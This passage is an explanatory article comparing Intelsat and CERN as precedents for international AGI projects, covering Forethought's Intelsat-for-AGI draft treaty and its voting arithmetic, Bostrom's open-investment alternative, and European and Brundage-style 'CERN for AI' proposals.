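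Forethought describes the policy as a prohibition on launching rival satellites from the United States. Under the softer 1967 wording, officials would judge each request separately and "may decline" it. They also left in place the members' right to information from Intelsat contracts. Forethought reports that Intelsat struggled to obtain technical information about military systems because it was an international organisation and other American export rules restricted arms technology.

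These controls gave Intelsat some exclusivity that its treaty did not clearly provide. The 1964 preamble sets out the aim of a single global system, but none of the articles forbids a member to build another, although Forethought says that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems. In practice, a European government that wanted its own satellite needed an American rocket to launch it. Control of rockets protected Intelsat much as control of uranium would have protected the Atomic Development Authority, except that one member, the United States, held that control and could use it for its own purposes.

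### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The 1971 agreement still referred to a single system, but it included a procedure for members that wanted a separate one. They had to consult the assembly, which could only make a recommendation. In 1974 France and West Germany launched their own satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket. Five years later Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, and could launch satellites without asking the United States. A European organisation, Eutelsat, was operating a regional system by 1982.

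American companies also wanted to compete, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed them to. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988, and during the 1990s such cables took over the telephone traffic between major cities that had been Intelsat's main business. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company that was meant to compete with it.

Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of use. This rule helped poorer countries, but it became a burden on Intelsat when competition forced it to lower its prices on busy routes between rich countries. It then had to lower them for remote countries too, where it had few rivals and could have charged much more. In the 1960s the United States had been willing to support such a system to win friends in the Cold War. Forethought explains that this reason largely disappeared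 after the Cold War, and the developed countries no longer supported the arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

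## The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who write for the research organisation Forethought, studied Intelsat because they think governments could develop AGI in a similar way. Earlier writers had mostly compared an international AGI project to CERN or the Manhattan Project. Hadshar and MacAskill expected AGI to have mainly commercial uses, so they looked for a precedent with customers and shareholders. In January 2026 MacAskill followed their report with a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". It names the founding members, divides the shares and sets the voting rules in enough detail to work out who would control the project.

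### The argument from Intelsat

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Hadshar and MacAskill present Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together and achieve their goals. The United States and its allies both gained from sharing the satellites, and Hadshar and MacAskill think they might gain even more from sharing AGI. The United States would have better access to its allies' researchers and chip industries, and other countries would be more likely to accept American AGI as legitimate.

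Intelsat is weaker evidence than it seems that a country would share strategically important technology. Satellites mattered strategically to the United States largely as propaganda, and sharing them made the propaganda more effective. But a country that shares the technology behind a military lead usually loses some of that lead.

Hadshar and MacAskill also admire how quickly the founders acted. The United States had not discussed a joint system with other governments before August 1962, and two years later it had a signed agreement. They attribute the speed to American urgency, the small number of parties and interim terms that postponed the hardest disagreements. Speed could matter again if AGI is only a few years away.

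In 1964 the United States accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on, because everyone expected its lead to shrink. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that it might refuse such a deal if it expected its lead in AI to grow. Its allies would then have reason to be wary too, since the United States would have little incentive to keep a promise to renegotiate if it no longer needed them.

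The United States used its early control of Intelsat to get satellites that could serve poorer countries as well as rich ones. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that an AGI project could likewise steer the technology toward safe and useful applications, by paying for some kinds of AI and prohibiting others. They consider Intelsat a promising model if governments decide to develop AGI jointly, but do not claim that governments should.

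### How AGI differs from satellites

Forethought concedes that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. The gains from AGI could be far larger, which might make a deal easier because even a small share would be very valuable. Governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites. The American government developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the rockets in the West, whereas private companies lead in AI and own almost all the chips. The United States also depends more on its allies now, especially on ASML and TSMC for advanced chips. That gives the allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, though they might slow the talks by holding out for better terms.

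The most serious difference is military. Hadshar and MacAskill expect AGI to help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. They accept that the United States might be unwilling to share it, and that arms export laws could prevent sharing even if the country were willing. They suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence, or giving a few founding members full access to the technology and everyone else much less. They also hope that AI might one day monitor how members use a model, or that it will strengthen defence before it strengthens attack.

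Restricting membership would help members trust each other, but it would not separate civilian technology from military technology. The Pentagon built its own satellites and left Intelsat to carry telephone calls. Such a separation is much harder with a general-purpose AI model, since the same weights might both draft a contract and plan a cyberattack.

### MacAskill's design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the detailed plan. MacAskill wrote it as part of research he does not expect to continue, and says it is closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications are. He thinks many of the details are wrong but hopes a concrete plan will be easier to criticise. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He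 now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make it safe.

MacAskill has two main aims for the project. It should have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. It should also prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship with the help of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

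There would be nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Hadshar and MacAskill suggested a group of only the Five Eyes as an answer to the military problem. Here MacAskill gives up some of the trust within that group for more control over chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founders, even though TSMC is based there, to improve the chances that China will join. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China and Taiwan could both buy shares later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

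The United States would receive 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages as the project needed money.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10%, the holders of the other 90% have to cover the whole cost. The United States would then pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion, or $21 billion each on average, and the buyers $256 billion. The United States would pay over $400 billion less than if it paid alone, but it would cover 58% of the cost for 52% of the profits.

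The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a large lead would let the project stop and start when necessary.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. The draft treaty would apply this rule to models trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. Members training such a model would also have to accept oversight to confirm that it was not gaining the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. MacAskill worries most about AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up its own improvement.

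To be in good standing, a non-member country would also have to show verifiably that it observes the same threshold, and refrain from attacking members, including by cyberattack. In return it would receive its share of the equity, cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI. Intelsat's treaty contained nothing so severe, and this exclusivity brings back part of the Baruch Plan.

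The arrangement would be interim, as Intelsat's was in 1964. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Who would control the votes

Votes would be proportional to equity, and a simple majority would decide most questions. With 52% of the equity, the United States could win these votes alone and block any proposal. The other countries would therefore have influence only where the rules required more than a simple majority.

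MacAskill's list of major decisions that would need more than a simple majority includes which company to hire, what principles the AI should follow, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether an outside country is in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty. Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list. The members would have to agree by a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy, which would link further development to safety measures. Within that policy, it seems, the United States could decide alone how fast to go.

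In the main text, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders hold 15 between them, so the nine together have 67% and can just pass a decision without any non-founder's support. If one of the eight holds more than a third of a percentage point and refuses, the others need votes from non-founders. Any four founders can block a decision by refusing, however few votes they have.

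Companies and individuals can buy shares in the project but receive no votes, which could change the balance. Forethought does not explain whether their shares still count toward the total when the project calculates a two-thirds majority. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The countries in good standing may have no votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive beyond those given to outsiders.

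| Share of the votes (%) | All equity votes | Companies hold the 23%, without votes | Only the founders vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.0 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight other founders | 15.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
| Countries in good standing | 10.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Buyers of the 23% | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

The United States would reach two thirds of the votes once companies held 22% of the equity, or 12% if the countries in good standing don't vote. It might even start above two thirds. Before the project sells any of the 23%, only 77% of the equity has an owner, so the United States would have 67.5% of the votes if unsold shares do not count.

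In all these cases, only the need for the founders' agreement would restrain the United States. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main text gives the fuller rule twice. But under the appendix's rule, an American government with 67.5% of the votes could choose the AI's principles, release its weights and rewrite the treaty on its own.

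Intelsat's supermajority rule was safer for the allies than MacAskill's fixed two-thirds threshold, because under Intelsat's rule the largest member always needed votes from others to pass a decision, however many it held itself.

### Objections to the plan

When Hadshar and MacAskill's report appeared on a discussion forum, one reader wrote that it would be hard or impossible to stop AGI technology from leaking out of a project with many members, and that this alone could make such a project a bad idea. Forethought replied that some spread might be good, because it would keep power from concentrating in one place. The project could also limit its membership and require strong security from its contractors and member governments. Intelsat gave its members technical information, but an AGI project need not give them all the weights. MacAskill added that members would have less reason to build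 frontier AI of their own and perhaps publish it. His point is plausible only for members satisfied with their place in the project, and most members would have little say in it.

Others fear that the project would hold too much power even if nothing leaked. Forethought itself published this objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compared a single Western project with several competing ones and concluded, very tentatively, that a single project was "probably net bad". Rival companies have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their best AI to keep their customers. A single project would have no such rivals and would probably work more closely with the American government. The paper also suggested that merging the Western projects could prompt China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the weights.

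MacAskill proposes putting several governments in charge, to make it harder for one leader to turn the project into an autocracy. In a simplified model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to do this. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With the six founders that MacAskill's main text requires, it would be less than 0.01%.

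These figures apply only where the other countries' consent is necessary. The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so the chance for those stays at 20%. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each country's politics are independent. One reader of the note objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. If the same movement came to power in several member states at once, the risk could be much closer to 20% than to 0.16%.

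The allies would also need protection if the United States broke its word, for instance by seizing the data centres once they contained AGI. MacAskill would put half of the computing capacity in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. He admits that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if the others broke the agreement.

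The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that no country could use them alone. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one method, which can hide an encryption key in a mathematical curve. Two points determine a straight line, but with only one point, the line could cross the vertical axis anywhere. Similarly, six points can determine a more complicated curve, but five reveal nothing about where it crosses the axis, which is where the key is hidden. If each of the nine founders held one point, any six of them could recover the key together.

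This protects the weights while they are in storage. To train or run the model, though, the project needs the weights in usable form inside its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The allies would have to shut the machines down before American officials could copy the weights. They could threaten this credibly only if they were willing to destroy an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

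A project with so many governments could also be slow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the other countries need influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. This would help, but deploying each new model is a major decision, so the founders might have to negotiate several times a year. Excluding deployment from the shared decisions would make the project faster but deprive the allies of one of their main powers.

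The United States would also have to want the project. MacAskill thinks it might join to share the costs and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own "Airbus for AGI". He considers such threats much more believable if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities grow very rapidly. He thinks they probably won't, which makes the project less likely.

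### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that the private sector develop AGI under government rules, with shares open to investors from every country. He considers this close to the present situation, since anyone with the means can already buy shares in firms such as Alphabet and Meta. He leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several.

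In his main example, a single company trades publicly in the United States. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy its shares, and even rival states may own up to perhaps 20% each. The American government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing an unsafe product. It also promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could place some of its data centres abroad so that no government could seize everything.

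Many people could own shares in the company without having much control over it. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, though he stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom hopes that votes as well as profits will be widely spread, but he would let the company reserve the shares with more votes for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

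Bostrom thinks his plan is more practical than an Intelsat or a CERN for AGI, mainly because the companies, stock markets and laws it relies on already exist. A treaty would take longer. Governments would have to find enormous sums for an official project, whereas private investors could pay for much of his plan. AI companies would probably prefer his plan to competing with an official project or depending on it for contracts. He also doubts that a CERN for AGI, with staff from many countries, could keep its secrets or work as fast as a company.

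He also trusts property rights more than treaties. When the United States cut Britain off from its atomic work after the war, it broke a written agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. Even a treaty that the Senate has ratified gives a foreign government no remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. But a shareholder can go to court under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Wealthy and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have their own reasons to defend the company.

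This protection is weakest in a security crisis, when it would matter most. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign property during such crises, and he warns that an AGI company could be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer. Compensation would also be a poor substitute for a say over the technology, because a foreign government that lost its shares might get its money back while the United States kept the AGI.

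MacAskill and Hadshar disagree with Bostrom about relying on a company to develop AGI, because nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power. If a company's AGI became strong enough to dominate the world, the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. They also expect that the government would step in before then and hastily set up a national project without allies. Bostrom answers the worry about power in part by leaving the company under American law, so that the company and the government can check each other. He intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

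Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a corporation, and that other countries might prefer it because an American company pays most of its taxes to the United States. He also calculates that wide share ownership would spread the gains more equally than a nationalised American project would. But this doesn't count against MacAskill's plan, which reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing, whether or not they can afford to invest.

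Neither plan would automatically stop a rival from building its own AGI. Bostrom thinks the United States might refuse to sell its most capable AI abroad because it has military uses, so China could continue its own programme even if it owned many shares. He thinks the prospect of profit might make China's effort a little smaller or less urgent, but is "certainly not enough" at present to make a rival give up.

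## How CERN kept research apart from military work

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that most of them could not afford alone. An accelerator drives particles such as protons to very high speeds so that physicists can study what happens when the particles hit a target. CERN has never had a nuclear reactor, although the word "nuclear" is in its official name. Its founders chose a part of nuclear physics with little direct military value and left reactors and bombs to national governments.

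### From the atomic talks to the laboratory

European physicists had led the study of the atomic nucleus before the Second World War. By the late 1940s, the best equipment was in the United States, where a new accelerator in California began producing discoveries in 1947. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who took part in the founding of CERN, recalls in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that no European country seemed willing to pay to stay at the front of the field.

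CERN grew partly out of the failed talks on the Baruch Plan. Physicists advising the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission met regularly during the talks and learned to work with diplomats. One of those diplomats, François de Rose of France, recalled in recollections published by CERN that Oppenheimer told him Europeans would have to pool their efforts to build the big machines of the future. This was a much smaller proposal than the authority Oppenheimer had helped to design, which would have owned the world's dangerous atomic plants.

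The physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in December 1949, in a message to a conference in Lausanne. He called for a shared European laboratory but did not mention nuclear physics. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea at a Florence meeting of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation. His resolution authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields too expensive for one country.

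Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, now had authority to act but very little money. Italy, France and Belgium promised about $10,000 between them. Auger chose expert consultants himself instead of asking governments to send representatives. In May 1951 the consultants suggested building two accelerators, a fairly conventional one that would be ready soon and another as powerful as any in the world. The British preferred a modest annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. One British physicist counted Auger's project among the "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO" (quoted in Petitjean 2006, *Cool heads in the cold war*).

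Governments committed to CERN in small steps. In February 1952 eleven of them signed an agreement creating a provisional council to plan the laboratory. The consultants had expected this stage to cost at most $250,000. Britain took part as an observer. By spring 1953 the planners estimated that the first seven years would cost 130 million Swiss francs, and in July twelve states, now including Britain, signed a permanent convention. It came into force on 29 September 1954, but builders had started digging near Geneva in May, before enough states had ratified it. Intelsat's founders also began with a provisional agreement, but it gave the United States control of the early decisions, whereas each member of CERN's provisional council had one vote.

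CERN's only communist founder was Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin in 1948. Kowarski writes that UNESCO invited all its European members to the conference that led to the provisional council, and that eastern Europe did not respond. According to Petitjean, the planners had explicitly excluded the eastern countries a year earlier. Both accounts could be true if the invitation was a formality. Either way, CERN began among states that were not Cold War rivals, and the Soviet bloc soon founded its own laboratory at Dubna.

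### Why CERN had no reactor

In the spring of 1950, a group of French physicists proposed that western Europe build a joint centre with both an accelerator and a reactor. Brookhaven, a laboratory that nine American universities had set up near New York, was getting both. Rabi wanted CERN to have only an accelerator. Many Europeans assumed that he supported a reactor too, because he had helped to found Brookhaven and liked to describe CERN as the same thing with governments in place of universities.

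In *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*, the historian John Krige quotes a later interview in which Rabi said that nuclear energy "smelled very much of the military" and of commercial interests. Rabi expected a shared reactor to cause rivalry. In a 2004 article for Physics Today, Krige explains that governments would have put their national interests and their own atomic dealings with Washington ahead of any common laboratory.

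Krige also thinks that Rabi wanted to include West Germany, and *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005) suggests that this was the main motive. The occupation laws barred German scientists from working with reactors, so a laboratory with a reactor would have had to exclude them. The two explanations are closely related, because the Allies imposed the ban for fear that Germans would make material for bombs.

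Rabi gave his explanation long afterwards, and the German motive is partly Krige's inference. But there is evidence from the time that Rabi had an accelerator in mind. The day after his speech, The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that he had proposed a nuclear physics laboratory "complete with cyclotron", a type of accelerator.

Kowarski gives a similar account from the European side. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend money, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone. The founders needed a field that avoided the "taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to fission that any success would help national atomic programmes. Kowarski says that high-energy physics was clearly the best candidate by June 1950, and that Rabi discussed it with the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi just before giving his speech. Rabi may have endorsed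 a choice that Europeans were already making. In December 1950, a meeting of physicists in Geneva chose an accelerator over a reactor.

Limiting CERN to accelerators was a less obvious choice then than it looks now. Krige notes that high-energy physics was not yet a separate field in the late 1940s, and that people associated physics with bombs, power stations and state secrets. The founders' choice helped to make high-energy physics a separate field.

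CERN is therefore an example of states avoiding a sensitive technology, and it offers little evidence of whether they could have shared one. Its members remained free to develop that technology at home. The British government decided to build thermonuclear weapons in 1954, the year CERN was founded, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

### What the United States gained

The United States did not become a member of CERN, and Rabi failed to get money for the laboratory from the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. He could, however, offer an assurance that the American government would not obstruct the project. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 had made this easier, since the Americans now had less to gain by keeping nuclear research secret from their allies.

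Krige argues in Physics Today that CERN served American interests. If Europeans did more basic research and published it, Americans could use the results while they worked on weapons. President Truman had announced his support for the hydrogen bomb a few months before Rabi's speech, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. In 1952 Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, told an American government commission that the United States had developed radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb from discoveries made abroad.

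American scientists could also visit CERN and learn what their foreign colleagues were able to do. A May 1950 State Department report, by a panel that included Rabi, recommended gathering such information discreetly through scientific exchanges. Krige infers that CERN could serve the same purpose, but his article gives no example of intelligence obtained there.

Washington also wanted western Europe, including West Germany, to recover and unite against communism. France feared a strong Germany, and in May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting coal and steel under common European control. CERN applied a similar idea to physics by letting German physicists return to important work in an organisation that did no military research.

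Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thought this gave Rabi too much weight. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, replied that Rabi's declaration essentially summed up earlier efforts by European physicists and politicians, and quoted Rabi's remark that he "bowed out" once UNESCO had adopted the resolution. Krige (2005), under the same title, answered that he had wanted to explain CERN's place in American plans for Europe, not to decide who deserved credit. The two views are compatible, since the Europeans could have designed the laboratory and still needed American goodwill. Schopper did not challenge Krige's account of the reactor.

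### How the convention works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The ban on military work applies to the laboratory, not to what its member states do elsewhere. Each state may also withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security, and the state is the only judge of that.

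Publishing its results makes CERN's ban on military work easier to trust. Members have little reason to fear that another member will take secret results, because there should be none. Outsiders also get the results without paying. Members pay for shared machines, training for their scientists and a say in what the laboratory does. CERN treated the World Wide Web, its best-known invention outside physics, the same way. It put the software in the public domain in 1993 and gave its members no special rights. A joint venture could not safely publish its results if they were dangerous in the wrong hands.

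CERN's highest body is its Council, where each member state has one vote. On Intelsat's early committee, by contrast, the United States had 61% of the votes. The table shows the main rules of the convention, as amended in 1971, and how many votes each would require today if all 25 members voted.

| Decision | Majority required | States needed out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | More than half of the members voting | 13 |
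| The budget | Two thirds of the members voting | 17 |
| New programmes, the choice of director-general and the scale of contributions | Two thirds of all members | 17 |
| Admitting a new member or changing the convention | All members | 25 |

Contributions are far from equal. Every three years, the Council sets a scale for them based on each country's average national income over the latest three years with available figures. Suppose CERN had only three members, with national incomes of $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion, and a budget of $1 billion. They would pay $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. The two smaller countries would have two thirds of the votes and could pass the budget over the objection of the country paying most of it.

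Large countries have some protection against this. The Council can cap any member's share of a programme's cost, and can change the cap later only if no participating member votes against it. A state can also stay out of some programmes and pay nothing toward them, though it must join at least one basic programme. Members could not leave during the convention's first seven years in force, but now any member can, usually by giving notice in one financial year and leaving at the end of the next. A large contributor's threat to leave would probably carry more weight than its single vote. Equal voting is also easier to accept when losing a vote costs a country money but does not endanger it.

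A member that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception. A state that joins later has to pay something toward equipment already bought, which reduces the other members' contributions.

CERN's membership has roughly doubled since its foundation, reaching 25 when Slovenia joined in 2025. Yugoslavia left in the early 1960s, for financial reasons according to CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration. The laboratory's annual budget is now more than a billion Swiss francs. CERN finished its first large accelerator in November 1959, ahead of a similar machine at Brookhaven. In 1983 its physicists discovered the W and Z particles, which carry one of the fundamental forces. In 2012 they used the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest accelerator, to find the Higgs boson, which confirmed the theory of how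 elementary particles acquire mass.

### The attempt to add fusion

In 1958 CERN's leaders considered taking up fusion research, which would have moved CERN closer to the technologies its founders had avoided. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases much of a hydrogen bomb's energy, and physicists hoped to use it in power stations as well. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had kept their fusion research secret until that year, when they released part of it. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes how CERN then proposed a joint study group with Euratom, an atomic energy organisation that six European countries had just set up. CERN's managers were partly looking for new work for their engineers, who would soon finish the large accelerator.

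Patrick Blackett, the British member of CERN's scientific committee, objected that fusion went beyond basic research and could lead to disputes over patents. Werner Heisenberg, the German member, warned that it would require another expensive machine. The committee eventually agreed to a study that could leave out practical applications. But the countries outside Euratom at first blocked the proposal in the Council. Britain had the most advanced fusion programme of any CERN member, and its delegate wanted only an informal survey.

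The study group met, with American participation, and helped physicists exchange reports and avoid repeating each other's work. But it did not lead to a joint research programme or a shared fusion laboratory. Britain began building its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, in 1960. Culham's first director was John Adams, who had built CERN's large accelerator and led the study group.

Historians explain this outcome in different ways. According to Hof, Dominique Pestre, who co-wrote CERN's official history, emphasised its decision to concentrate on new accelerators, in line with its original purpose. Hof gives more weight to competition between governments and to Britain's wish to protect its lead. The case is limited evidence on whether CERN could have shared a military technology, because the research under discussion was civilian and Britain also opposed Euratom for political reasons.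 Still, the country with the most advanced programme was among the most reluctant to share it, much as Rabi had feared would happen with a reactor.

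## Proposals for a CERN for AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy credits him as the first to do so publicly. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he wanted an international project on CERN's scale that would fund ambitious basic research, bring together many disciplines and share its results with the world. His proposal was fairly close to the real CERN, but later writers used the name for very different institutions. Sastry and colleagues listed a "CERN for AI Safety" and a "CERN for AI for Good", among others, and one plan that cites CERN as a precedent would forbid everyone else to build advanced AI.

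In *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), the American think tank RAND sorted these competing descriptions into five concepts. It proposed comparing their value using the economist Michael Porter's five forces, a test he devised for business strategy. The forces are competition among existing firms, the threat of new firms, the threat of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers and the bargaining power of customers. A company can expect good profits where these forces are weak.

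Porter's five competitive forces are weak for CERN, because hardly anyone else can build a very large accelerator and physicists have no substitute for one. All five would probably be strong for a laboratory that trained frontier AI models. It would compete with OpenAI and Google, buy chips from Nvidia and lose users to free models, while falling costs would let new rivals in. A laboratory that only studied safety would have fewer competitors, but it would depend on companies for access to their models, and Ho and colleagues thought companies might refuse. Porter's test is less helpful for judging danger, because it considers a new rival's threat to profits, while a rival with dangerous AI could threaten the members themselves.

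Three detailed plans for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European laboratory. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed merging the leading AI projects into one in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI.

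| | European laboratory | Brundage's merger | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AI that people can trust, and strengthen Europe's economy | Develop AI well beyond human level safely, and spread its benefits | Prevent a catastrophe by controlling all advanced AI |
| Members | EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | A small group of countries and companies that grows steadily | Open to all states, perhaps led by the US and China |
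| Work outside the project | Continues freely | Falls far behind, if the project succeeds | Illegal above a set amount of computation |
| Secrecy | Open research with partners, and closer control of sensitive work | Secret weights, but public scrutiny of the organisation | Strict secrecy, even among the project's own scientists |
| Companies | Pay for research, license the results and rent computing capacity | Join as members | May build only less advanced AI |

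### The European laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues start from Europe's economic weakness. They cite estimates that European companies lag 40% to 70% behind American ones in adopting AI, and a survey in which organisations that trusted AI were 26% more likely to adopt it. The laboratory they propose would therefore try to make general-purpose AI reliable and easier to understand. It would also turn promising methods into large models, apply them to social problems and work on better hardware.

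*CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the International Center for Future Generations, estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year, several times CERN's annual budget. Most of the money would pay for computing. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on no more than five campuses joined by fast data links.

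Although the laboratory is named after CERN, Petropoulos and colleagues took much of its structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors money and wide freedom to choose whom they fund. The European laboratory's programme directors would work with universities and companies in the same way. The laboratory would also have in-house teams working closely together, which would make secrets easier to keep and help new ideas spread quickly among staff.

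Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The experts would give their feedback in public. Since they could only advise, this publicity would be their main way to deter governments from releasing a model too early.

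Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They think this would make it accountable but let it act almost as fast as a start-up. Members also wouldn't have to negotiate a new treaty like CERN's. However, EU law would govern the laboratory, and its founding members would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which are outside the EU. Later members could join in tiers, which would protect sensitive technology.

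A European CERN for AI would be an ordinary joint venture, since it would place no restrictions on outsiders. If it succeeded, Europe would depend less on American and Chinese companies and might have safer methods to offer them. But those companies could ignore the methods, and the world would have one more frontier developer.

### Brundage's merger

Brundage gave feedback on the European blueprint, but his own plan is far more ambitious. He argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, and perhaps not the one with the most advanced AI. A single project could combine their skills. If it were far enough ahead, it could also slow down when safety required, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety entirely.

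Brundage calls his sequence of steps "The 5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels of three scales. The members would first reach level 5 on RAND's scale for the security of model weights. They would then work out how to reach level 4 on the safety scale, and only after that build AI with level 5 capabilities. Finally, they would distribute "distilled" versions around the world, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Brundage puts security first because, without it, thieves, including reckless ones, would probably steal any advance the members made.

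Much of this security does not exist yet. Some chips have a protected area that makes data harder to steal, but Brundage notes that a full-sized model does not fit inside it. The largest AI data centres are insecure, and the secure ones that governments run are presumably much smaller. He suggests companies could begin by sharing a guarded site and its power supply, with separate chips for each company. They could do this without handing over secrets, and it would be useful even if the merger never took place.

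The later steps require much more trust from members. The project might have to divide its knowledge of training methods among different teams, so that one defector could not take all of it to a rival. But staff who know only part of the work are less able to assure outsiders that the whole project is honest. Brundage accepts that such divisions may go too far, and the project would then have to rely on having more compute than anyone else. He also suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences. He acknowledges that the project could become, or appear to become, an arm of American national security. Foreign members might well suspect the agency's experts of using their access for more than testing.

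Brundage considers the biggest obstacle to be the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. The order of his steps makes the problem harder, because members would begin pooling their most valuable knowledge only when security and safety were well advanced, and would presumably keep competing with each other until then. The lead that is supposed to give them time for safety would come near the end, and it would depend on who joined. If China or one of the largest American companies stayed outside and close behind, the merged project would face much the same pressure as its members do now.

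### MAGIC

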